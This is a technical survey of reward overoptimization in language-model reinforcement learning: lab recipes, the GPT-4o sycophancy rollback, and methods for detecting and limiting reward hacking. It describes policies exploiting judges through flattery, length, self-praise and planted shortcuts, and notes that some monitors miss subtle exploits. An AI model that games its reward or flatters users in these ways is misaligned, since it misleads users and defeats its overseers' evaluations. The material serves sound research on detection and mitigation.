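$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}).$$

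DeepSeek used more than ten teachers. GLM-5's final stage is similar, but its teachers are checkpoints from its own earlier stages. The stage is meant to recover skills lost along the way. It uses only the token the student wrote, and that token's advantage is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the teacher gives the token 0.5 and the student gives it 0.1, the advantage is ln 5, or about 1.6. DeepSeek compares the full distributions because it found the single-token version noisy and often unstable.

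The final stage therefore has no reward for the student to exploit. The objective includes KL divergence again, but it now measures distance from the trained specialists instead of the starting model, so it can't undo anything the specialists learned.

The identity used earlier to find the ideal penalized policy also shows that a student can learn all of its teacher's errors. If a specialist teacher has reached its optimum π\*, minimizing the student's divergence from it is equivalent to maximizing the specialist's penalized reward. The student then learns whatever exploits the reward model or judge rewarded in the specialist, even though that grader never scores the student's outputs.

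Using several teachers on the same prompt could dilute an exploit. With two equally weighted teachers, the best student gives each response a probability proportional to the square root of the product of the teachers' probabilities. If a writing specialist uses a flattering opening 90% of the time and another specialist uses it 0.1% of the time, the student would use it about 9% of the time, much less than the teachers' average of 45%. But DeepSeek intends the student to learn mainly from the specialist relevant to each task. If only the writing specialist teaches writing, no other teacher counteracts the exploit.

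Specialists still make the problem easier to manage. A developer can give the writing specialist its own KL weight and stop training it when its answers start to get worse, while the mathematics specialist continues training. In a mixed run, one checkpoint has to serve every domain. DeepSeek, however, says it made the change to avoid the performance loss that often comes with mixed reinforcement learning or with merging models' weights.

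DeepSeek trained the specialists with GRPO, using settings close to its earlier ones. It doesn't report a KL weight for them, but it mentions reference models in its training system, which suggests that at least some runs had a penalty.

DeepSeek also dropped scalar reward models for V4. For tasks that are hard to verify, it wrote rubrics and used the policy itself as the judge, training it to judge and answer at the same time with a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek expects the policy's reasoning ability to carry over to its grading, and describes the resulting scores as highly robust.

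Having a policy grade itself is risky, because rewards from the policy or a frozen copy of it became unreliable in earlier runs by Goel and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues. An important difference in DeepSeek's design is that human annotations also train the judging and could correct it as the policy changes. Whether the annotations are enough depends on how many of the policy's new ways of exploiting the reward they cover, which DeepSeek does not report alongside its claim.

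Training the judge by reinforcement learning can also introduce errors. Su and colleagues note that developers usually reward a judge for reaching the right verdict, so a judge that picks the correct response gets the same reward whether or not its reasoning is sound. They report interference between domains and widespread reward hacking when one judge trains on several domains together. Training a 7-billion-parameter judge on mathematics raised its mathematics accuracy from 86.6% to 96.4% but lowered its safety accuracy from 71.9% to 68.9%. When they added code to the training data, mathematics accuracy fell to 94.0%.

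Distilling specialist judges into one judge raised the average benchmark score by about 5% relative to mixed training. The benchmarks test judges on already written responses, and such benchmarks have been poor predictors of how reliable a judge stays when a policy trains against it.

### What these recipes can show

Side by side, the published recipes don't sort neatly by KL penalty:

| Model | KL penalty in general training | General reward | Problem reported | Response |
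|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | β = 0.001, with resets | Reward models | Reward rose while programming scores fell | Preference reward only in the last 400 steps |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Varies by domain | LLM judge with rubrics | No hacking described | |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Weight not given | Policy as its own judge | No hacking described | |
| MiniMax-M1 | None | LLM judge | Longer outputs without better results | Monitoring and recalibration |
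| MiniMax-M2 | None | Mixed, with user feedback for role-play | Risk of hacking in role-play | Cleaned feedback, entropy monitoring |
| Olmo 3 | None | LLM judge for chat | No overoptimization found | |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | None | Rules and a reward model | Poor scores for long reasoning | Scoring only the final answer |
| GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 | Not specified | Rules, reward models and judges | Reward models easier to exploit | Combined graders |

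The two clearest reports of hacking come from R1, which was trained with a very light KL penalty, and M1, which was trained without one. Olmo 3 was also trained without one, and its developers reported no hacking. None of these developers published a comparison of general training with and without the penalty, using the same grader and data, so differences between the models could come from the grader, the share of verifiable tasks, the length of training or the starting model.

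Published reports also favor successful runs. When overoptimization ruins a model, the company normally discards the checkpoint and tries again, and its technical report describes the run that worked. Reports on released models could therefore look much the same whether half of all KL-free general runs failed or none did. DeepSeek's graph of a failing run is valuable because such graphs are rare.

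The reports show that large developers with carefully built graders also encounter reward hacking, not just academics training small models with weak judges. They also show that a developer can train a competitive general-purpose model without a KL penalty, at least when verifiable tasks make up much of the training or someone intervenes during the run.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it had become sycophantic. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

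In a detailed account published in early May, OpenAI attributed the change partly to a new learned reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Adding a reward can change which answers training favors. Suppose an honest answer gets 1.0 from the primary reward and 0.2 from user ratings, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of 0.5, the honest answer has the higher total, 1.10 to 1.05. At a weight of 0.7, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.23 to 1.14. Training then pushes the policy toward flattery, even though the primary reward is unchanged and still scores the honest answer higher.

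The case can't isolate the effect of the user-feedback reward, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have combined to cause the problem. It has not published the KL setting, so the case is not evidence for or against the penalty.

OpenAI's update shows that an error in the reward can go uncorrected through testing and release. The offline evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. It later called that decision a mistake and said it would block launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when the metrics look good.

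## How can overoptimization be noticed when true quality cannot be measured?

Several signals can warn of overoptimization without a measure of true quality, but each misses some kinds of hacking. The training reward is a poor guide because training pushes it up whether the policy is improving or exploiting the grader. A sudden jump to the maximum is suspicious, as in the runs where policies appended easy problems to their answers, but a steady rise could reflect either improvement or exploitation. In all four main runs in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the training judge's score was highest at the final checkpoint or within 25 steps of it. With the weak judge, however, the score from the panel of stronger models peaked in the middle of training.

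Training loss is no better at revealing overoptimization. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a computing platform on which some training runs hacked their reward and others stayed healthy. A rule that stopped runs when the loss leveled off caught 38% of the hacking runs and also stopped 25% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped runs after two consecutive drops in a held-out evaluation score caught 99% of the hacking runs and stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones. The simulation made that score drop in every hacking run, so these figures are weak evidence about real training. The rule is still a sensible way to use a noisy signal, but the developer first needs a signal that falls when quality falls.

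### The policy's answers with the rubric in view

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't need a judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes $K = 10$ responses to each of $N = 300$ prompts with the rubric added to its instructions. The same policy then computes the probability of every response twice, with the rubric in view and without it. The self-internalization gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{i,j}) - \ell^{\text{rubric}}(o_{i,j})\Big],$$

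where $o_{i,j}$ is response $j$ to prompt $i$, and $\ell$ is its average log-probability per token. If a response averages −0.9 per token without the rubric and −0.5 with it, it contributes −0.4. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write unaided what it would write with the rubric in front of it. With its sign reversed, it estimates a KL divergence per token between two uses of the current policy, so it doesn't involve the reference model.

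The gap and the panel's score had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. Two curves that rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge, the gap then leveled off or reversed, while with the strong judge it kept closing until the end of the run.

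This suggests a stopping rule of keeping the checkpoint where the gap is closest to zero. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the rule picked the checkpoint the panel scored highest for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and one 75 steps too early for the 32-billion-parameter policy. Its choices scored at most 0.13% below the panel's best score, while the checkpoints with the highest training reward scored 0.45% to 1.81% below it. The rule worked well, but even choosing by training reward lost little on the panel's scores. The smallest policy's later decline on HealthBench was larger, at about 5% of its peak score.

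The calculation requires 3,000 responses per checkpoint but no calls to frontier models. But the developer can recognize a peak only after it has passed, so they have to train beyond it and keep the earlier checkpoints.

The gap could also close because the answers written with the rubric in view got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the weak-judge runs, and the panel's scores for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Longer responses don't explain the pattern either, since responses lengthened most with the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

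A more serious limitation is that using the gap to measure overoptimization assumes the rubric captures true quality. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing even though the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when it compared them without the rubric. The gap can therefore show that a policy is exploiting a judge's misreadings, but not that the rubric itself is flawed. These runs also had a light KL penalty and only one seed per setting, and nobody has tested the gap on a long run with β = 0.

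### The size of the gradient

The gradient norm measures how steeply the expected reward changes with the model's weights, and tracking it takes almost no extra compute because training already computes the gradient. When Ackermann and colleagues trained their smaller policy on GSM8K with a judge and no regularization, the norm rose as the policy began to exploit the judge.

Their explanation assumes that true quality changes gradually between similar responses. If a grader gives two nearly identical responses very different scores, it must be wrong about at least one of them. For example, a grader may give a wrong answer a high score only when it contains certain stray brackets. A policy that depends on such an exploit sits on a sharp peak of the reward, where small changes to its weights greatly reduce its reward.

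To test this, they trained a summarizer with 1 billion parameters against a proxy reward model, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. At each checkpoint, they perturbed the weights in 32 random ways and recorded the largest drop in proxy reward as a measure of sharpness. They also measured the proxy's error on pairs of the policy's own summaries. Sharpness and error both fell as the gradient norm fell.

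A high norm isn't proof of hacking, though. In the same experiment, it spiked at the start of each training stage, while the policy was learning quickly. A rise late in a run, after the reward has settled, is probably more suspicious.

A low gradient norm can also be misleading. Ackermann and colleagues warn that a proxy reward might have flat but incorrect maxima, which monitoring the gradient norm would miss, though they did not encounter such a case. Length and self-praise could plausibly create such maxima, because a judge that scores them highly may do so almost regardless of wording, so the reward would have no sharp peak.

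The algorithm may also matter. These experiments used Dr. GRPO. Standard GRPO rescales the scores in every group, so its gradient norm may follow the shape of the reward less closely.

### Outliers inside a reward model

A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, or vector, before it computes a score. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use these vectors to look for hacking. They train a special reward model, InfoRM, with a penalty on any information in the vector that doesn't help predict human preferences. They then collect the vectors of responses from the model before reinforcement learning and compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For a new response with vector $s$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

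$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu).$$

The quantity $d^2$ measures squared distance relative to how much ordinary responses vary in each direction. A shift of 1 adds 16 to $d^2$ in a direction where ordinary responses have a standard deviation of 0.25, but only 0.25 where the standard deviation is 2. If the ordinary vectors are normally distributed, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution. A response counts as an outlier if a distance at least as large as its own would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The warning signal is the share of outliers among the policy's responses.

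Miao and colleagues trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With standard reward models, the share of outliers started low and later rose sharply. Across 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 labeled as hacked, for faults such as excessive caution or repetition, were consistently far from the ordinary ones. But GPT-4's labels were based on familiar faults, so the result doesn't show that the method would detect a subtle new one.

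The method also requires InfoRM, because outliers in a standard reward model were scattered and did not reliably indicate hacking. A developer who trains with an LLM judge would have to collect preference data and build InfoRM just for monitoring. The method also measures distance from the original model's responses, so it could miss an exploit that resembles those responses and might flag a new kind of good answer.

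The policy's internal states may contain a similar signal. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a policy that exploited a reward model's preference for apologies until training collapsed. Its internal states for eight hacked responses differed clearly from those for eight normal ones. This sample is very small, and the states for the same response changed a lot during training, so a detector built at one step might not work later.

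### KL divergence as a gauge

A developer can measure KL divergence without penalizing it. As Lambert explains, the usual method is to sample responses from the policy and compute their probabilities under the reference model. A run without a KL penalty has to load a reference model for this, but only at checkpoints. With 300 responses whose log-ratios have a standard deviation of 10 nats, the standard error of the KL estimate is about 0.6 nats.

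A KL threshold is meaningful if it comes from a previous run with the same grader, prompts and recipe, in which someone measured true quality. Otherwise it can be far off. In the earlier numerical example of Gao and colleagues' law, gold reward peaked at a KL of 55 nats with one reward model and at 403 nats with a slightly better one.

Theory gives only a loose upper limit on the damage. If the proxy and gold rewards both lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a drift of $D$ nats can change the average difference between them by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. At 0.02 nats the limit is 0.2. At 2 nats it is 2, which is the largest change possible on this scale, so the limit rules out nothing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) derives a limit that also grows with distance, and shows with a counterexample that distance alone can't rank policies by their vulnerability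 to hacking.

The three-response example from earlier shows why. The reference model gives the good response 30% of the time and the exploit 0.1% of the time, and its mean gold reward is 0.30. A policy that always gives the good response has a KL divergence of 1.2 nats and a gold reward of 1. A policy that gives the exploit about 26% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model has the same divergence and a gold reward of about −0.03.

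In real training, too, policies with similar KL divergence from the starting model can differ in quality. When Ackermann and colleagues plotted gold score against KL divergence for their summarizer, runs that periodically reset the reference model did better than runs with a fixed reference at any penalty weight they tried.

A sudden change in KL divergence may be more informative than its level. KL divergence surged in the run where responses shrank to openings such as "Thought process:". But a fluent exploit may add only a few nats per response, which could go unnoticed in a long run. Sorting the sampled responses by log-ratio and reading those at the top may help, since the reference model was least likely to write them compared with the trained model.

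### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues automated this kind of reading with a language-model agent and tested it on the six hacked runs from CHERRL, their environment with planted biases. The agent received the prompts, rubrics, responses, step numbers and total scores, but not the unbiased scores or any description of the bias. It could open any checkpoint, run its own statistics and record hypotheses. It typically compared early and late responses, guessed a shortcut, measured how often the shortcut appeared, and narrowed down the step where it began to spread.

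They compared the agent with a simpler monitor that used the same model, Qwen3.5-plus. This monitor examined three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, one step at a time. The steps at which each dated the onset of hacking were:

| Task | Bias | Known onset (range) | Agent | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
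| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 (68–79) | 75 | no alarm |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | no alarm |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | no alarm |

The agent's errors total 120 steps, 82 of them from the layout run, where hacking developed so gradually that its onset is hard to date. Four of its six estimates fall within the known range, and the other two are 5 and 6 steps early. An investigation cost about 5 cents on average. Giving the simple monitor the scores did not help, and it still missed three runs. A single response with a friendly closing looks harmless, and the problem is visible only when almost every late response has one.

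The agent's explanations were less dependable than its dates. For the warm-closing run, it blamed padding with comments about the answer itself.

The test was also easier than monitoring a live run. The agent had the complete log, including late responses in which the shortcut was obvious, so the results don't show that it would have raised an alarm at step 75. Every run had been hacked, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Each run also had one planted bias with a visible pattern. A policy that learns to make more convincing errors might leave no pattern to count.

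### Other judges and human readers

A held-out grader is the most direct substitute for true quality. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the optimized reward model's score and a held-out grader's score as a measure of overoptimization. Wahi cautions that this gap depends on the two scoring scales and recommends reporting both scores separately. The gap can also widen while the policy is still improving by the held-out score.

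Using judges from several model families reduces the risk that they share the training judge's weaknesses, but doesn't eliminate it. Some policies have learned invented rules and plausible errors that also deceived judges they never trained against. In the panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues, three judges from three companies each agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Compared with the verdicts of medical and science experts, each scored only about 80 out of 100 on a measure that weights passes and failures equally. The two figures come from different responses and different measures, but they suggest that the models share errors that people don't make, and that their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges.

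A narrow check with a known answer can be more useful than another overall score. Wahi describes an automated process that repeatedly revised the prompt of a defect-finding system. One revision raised a judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23% to 80% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

People can encounter a common exploit by reading only a few responses. At the onset of hacking in CHERRL, roughly a fifth of responses earned the planted bonus, so a random sample of 20 would have a 99% chance of including at least one. If an exploit appears in only 1% of responses, a reader would need a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it. Reading the highest-scoring responses first should shorten the search.

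The exploit is harder to recognize than to come across. Five of CHERRL's authors labeled 120 responses without knowing when in training the policy had written them, and at least four of the five agreed on 84% of the responses. But they knew which shortcut to look for. Someone who doesn't should compare early and late responses to the same prompts, then count any suspected habit at several checkpoints. MiniMax did something similar for M1 when it checked whether responses were getting longer without the model solving more tasks.

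To notice answers that are plausible but false, the reader also needs to know the subject. In the medical run with the strong judge, someone without medical training could notice that the answers had nearly tripled in length, but probably not that they contained more false claims.

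## What can limit overoptimization without a KL penalty?

Several methods limit overoptimization without relying on a fixed KL penalty by changing the optimizer, the reward or the training schedule. Some raise the peak gold reward, while others only slow the decline after the peak. A slower decline helps developers who can't tell which checkpoint is best, as is usual when true quality is hard to measure, while a higher peak also helps those who can.

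### Gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a penalty on steepness. If $J(\theta)$ is the expected proxy reward of a policy with weights θ, training maximizes

$$J(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $\|\nabla J\|$ is the gradient norm and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The objective contains no reference model, so the policy can move as far from its starting point as the reward leads it.

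Differentiating the new term exactly requires second derivatives, which are expensive for a language model. The researchers approximate them with one extra gradient:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the expected reward at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a small distance against it, to $\theta - hg$, where the expected reward is slightly lower. Compute the gradient $g'$ there, reusing the same sampled responses.
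3. Return to the original weights and update them in the direction $g - \frac{\gamma}{h}(g - g')$.

The difference between $g$ and $g'$ measures how fast the slope changes. Where the slope is constant, the two gradients match and the update is ordinary. In the GSM8K runs, γ and $h$ were both 0.001, so the formula reduces to $g'$, apart from the clipping of large gradients. Each update then uses the gradient at a point slightly below the policy's current position.

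The gradient penalty favors flat peaks over sharp ones. At a small distance $x$ from the top of a peak with curvature $c$, the gradient is $cx$ and the penalty is proportional to $c^2x^2$. A peak ten times as sharp has a hundred times the penalty at the same distance. The penalty is zero at the top of either peak, but noisy updates keep the policy moving around the top.

The link from flatness to accuracy rests on the assumption, introduced earlier, that true quality changes gradually between similar responses. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses never differ by more than $D$. Let $P$ be the share of response pairs that are similar but whose proxy scores differ by more than $K$, with $K$ larger than $D$. Then the proxy's average loss on comparisons exceeds that of the true reward by at least

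$$2P\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(D)\big)^2.$$

If $D = 0.5$, $K = 3$ and a tenth of pairs are affected, the excess is at least 0.02. Affected pairs are rare on a flat peak, which removes this source of error.

The proof doesn't carry over directly to text. It treats responses as points in a continuous space and assumes that the policy draws them from a normal distribution. Text has no natural distance of this kind. If distance means the number of changed characters, true quality can change abruptly, because changing one digit in the last line of a solution can make a right answer wrong. The argument also covers only sharp errors. Gradient regularization could even push the policy toward the flat but incorrect maxima mentioned earlier, such as those created by a judge's general preference for long answers.

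The case for the method therefore rests mainly on experiments. They used the same tasks and graders as the KL comparisons described earlier:

| Task and grader | Policy size (parameters) | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5 billion | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5 billion | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3 billion | 52.8% | 59.2% |
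| GSM8K, LLM judge | 0.5 billion | 24.2% ± 1.7 | 41.0% ± 2.8 |
| GSM8K, LLM judge | 1.5 billion | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K, rule | 0.5 billion | 44.2% ± 1.2 | 56.2% ± 1.0 |
| GSM8K, rule | 1.5 billion | 72.4% | 75.7% |

On AlpacaFarm the researchers tuned the KL penalty. For the largest model they list two values of β but only one of γ, so a wider search doesn't explain gradient regularization's 6.4-point advantage. In three runs of the whole pipeline with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, gradient regularization won each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Its win rate ranged from 28% to 40%, so the reward model and the starting policy affected the win rate much more than the choice of regularization did.

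The judged GSM8K comparison is less even. The researchers tuned neither method's strength for this task, but they tried two learning rates for gradient regularization. A tuned KL penalty might have narrowed the 12-point gap.

Gradient regularization did better than both the KL penalty and no regularization when the grader was a rule. This makes it attractive for mixed runs, where a KL penalty strong enough for chat might limit improvement in mathematics. It also adds little time to training. In one set of mathematics experiments, computing the extra gradient lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds per step.

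### Reference resets

A reference reset keeps the KL penalty but moves the point from which it measures drift. Ackermann and colleagues replaced the reference model with the current policy every 200 steps. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary:

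| Policy | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Three of the four policies improved a lot, but the strongest did not improve. On AlpacaFarm, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for the smallest policy but worse for the other two, by 3.6 points for the largest.

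In theory, resets should be equivalent to a weaker penalty. The optimal policy in each stage multiplies the previous one by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so after $k$ stages

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(k\,r(y)/\beta\big).$$

Five stages at β = 0.3 therefore have the same optimum as a single run at β = 0.06. If this were the whole explanation, lowering β would work just as well.

Using a lower β with a fixed reference did not work as well as resetting the reference. By step 1,200, a run with resets at β = 0.3 and a run with a fixed reference at β = 0.06 had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Lowering β in stages while keeping the original reference helped, but it did not match resets either. Resets must therefore affect how the policy changes during training as well as the final policy.

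Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to flatness. Within each stage, the gradient norm fell only after the proxy reward had leveled off, and the reward model's error fell with it. The next stage then started from a region where the proxy was more accurate, and the new reference kept the policy near that region. Longer stages worked better, which fits this account, although 400 steps per stage took too much compute. The comparison doesn't prove that flatness is the cause, because the two optima coincide only if every stage runs to completion.

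These runs used penalty weights of 0.2 to 0.4, so they offer little support for DeepSeek-R1's resets, which accompanied a β of 0.001.

### Dropping rubric criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. *Rubric Dropout*, published in August 2026, removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step and always keeps at least three. It scores all responses to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

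Dropout makes an advantage less reliable when it depends on one criterion. Suppose one response beats its group's average by one point on a single criterion, while another beats it by 0.1 on each of ten. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both responses have an average advantage of 0.5 before normalization, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. The paper offers this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. A single-criterion exploit still has a positive average advantage, so dropout will probably slow the exploit but not stop it.

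The experiments fit that expectation. The researchers trained Qwen3 policies on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policies' responses on two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. With about half the criteria dropped, the gold scores were as follows:

| Policy and benchmark | Peak, full rubric | Peak, dropout | Steps 400–600, full rubric | Steps 400–600, dropout |
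|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, ResearchQA | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, HealthBench-Hard | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, ResearchQA | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, HealthBench-Hard | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, ResearchQA | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Late in training, dropout raised scores by up to 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA, but it barely changed peak scores. Even with dropout, the largest policy's ResearchQA score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without it. Dropout's advantage lasted when the researchers extended the largest policy's runs to two full passes over the data.

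Dropout rates between 20% and 50% matched or beat the full rubric on the medical task. A rate of 60% did slightly worse, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered all aspects of quality. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses in a group also did worse than using the rubric unchanged.

Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, which improved gold scores further on both tasks at every model size.

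### Repairing rubrics before training

Dropping criteria from a rubric doesn't add any that are missing. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces RubricArmor, a method for finding missing or vague criteria before reinforcement learning begins. One language model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if it lowers the flawed response's score and a reviewing model finds the other criteria intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

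For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris. An answer that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks, so the repaired rubric checks the continent too.

Yang and colleagues measured a rubric's accuracy as how often it gives the better of two responses the higher score. RubricArmor averaged 77.1% across nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the question. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing a response, and to 72.8% when it wrote a response without deliberate defects.

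They then used GRPO to train three policies of 3 to 7 billion parameters on rubrics for 2,000 user queries. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but often by a small margin. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0, it beat the best competing rubrics by 1.5 points for the 3-billion-parameter policy, 0.3 for the 4-billion one and 1.3 for the 7-billion one.

Yang and colleagues call their evidence on reward hacking indirect. They report only final scores, so better rubrics might have raised the peak, slowed a later fall, or simply helped the policy learn more. GPT-4.1 judged the trained policies, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked responses during rubric repair, so the two could miss the same flaws. The repairs also cover only tricks that the attacking model found in advance.

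### Writing new penalties during training

A method called Dynalize looks for exploits in the policy's own responses while it trains. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of active penalties that } y \text{ triggers}),$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is an ordinary reward model's score. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favor and adds at most one new penalty. A smaller judge checks every response against the active list, and a penalty leaves the list when no sampled response triggers it.

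Baldo and colleagues trained a policy with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token, for 200 steps on two tasks: counseling, with a reward model based on psychologists' preferences, and short stories. With the reward model alone, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. By the end of training, almost all the stories contained "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. The share of reasoning passages that named the source of the story prompts, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

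Independent benchmarks improved with the penalties, both at the best checkpoint and at the end:

| Task | Best, reward model alone | Best, with penalties | End, reward model alone | End, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling (1 to 6) | 3.69 | 3.92 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Stories (0 to 100) | 58.9 | 62.1 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

The model that wrote the penalties also scored these benchmarks, which could have favored the method. Two other judges regraded the counseling conversations and found a similar or larger advantage late in training. Both conditions trained with a KL regularizer, so the experiment doesn't test a KL-free run. It shows a policy hacking its reward model despite some KL regularization.

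The method's main drawback is that it requires an extra judgment on every response. It also reacts only once an exploit is fairly common, because a new penalty requires evidence from at least two of the 16 prompts in the sample. An exploit in 5% of responses would meet that condition in about 47% of samples, and one in 20% of responses in about 99%. The model reading the sample still has to recognize the exploit, and plausible factual errors would be much harder to spot than a repeated opening.

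### Pessimistic and robust rewards

A reward model can also be trained to lower its highest scores unless human comparisons support them. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly use it to select the highest-scoring of $n$ sampled responses. They then fine-tune it to score the selected responses lower relative to a reference policy's responses, while still predicting the human comparisons in its training data.

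On Reddit summaries, the best of several responses, as chosen by the original reward model, beat the human-written summary 32.0% of the time. Choosing with the pessimistic reward model raised this to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also used PPO without a KL penalty to train a policy on the pessimistic reward. The policy moved far from its starting distribution but did about as well as, or better than, several methods that rely on KL regularization. These results show that a large KL divergence doesn't necessarily mean poor quality, but they don't show how gold reward changes as optimization continues.

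Too much pessimism about the reward can prevent useful learning. Wang and colleagues compare two ways of allowing for error in the reward. Standard robust optimization considers every reward function within some distance of the learned one and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward. Their method instead minimizes the worst-case regret, which is the gap in reward between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same reward function.

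Suppose three responses have proxy scores of 3, 2 and 0, and the errors in these scores add up to at most 2. Standard robust optimization gives the first two responses a probability of 0.5 each, because an adversary would put all the error on the most probable response. Minimizing regret gives them 0.75 and 0.25, hedging less because it makes more use of the proxy's ranking. In training, minimizing regret adds a bonus for responses with high proxy scores but low probability under the policy. The allowance for error grows with the KL divergence.

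Wang and colleagues tested many methods on one system, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy without an explicit KL penalty, with five seeds each. The gold scores are improvements over the initial policy:

| Method | Peak gold reward | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust regret | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Several reward models, minus their disagreement | 1.00 | 36.2 |
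| BSPO (discourages unfamiliar responses) | 0.96 | 42.2 |
| Several reward models, averaged | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 44.7 |
| Standard robust optimization | 0.79 | 33.3 |

Robust regret raised the peak by 13% over plain GRPO, but the researchers tuned its settings using a stronger reward model, which a developer might not have. They also note that every method could get worse once the policy drifted too far.

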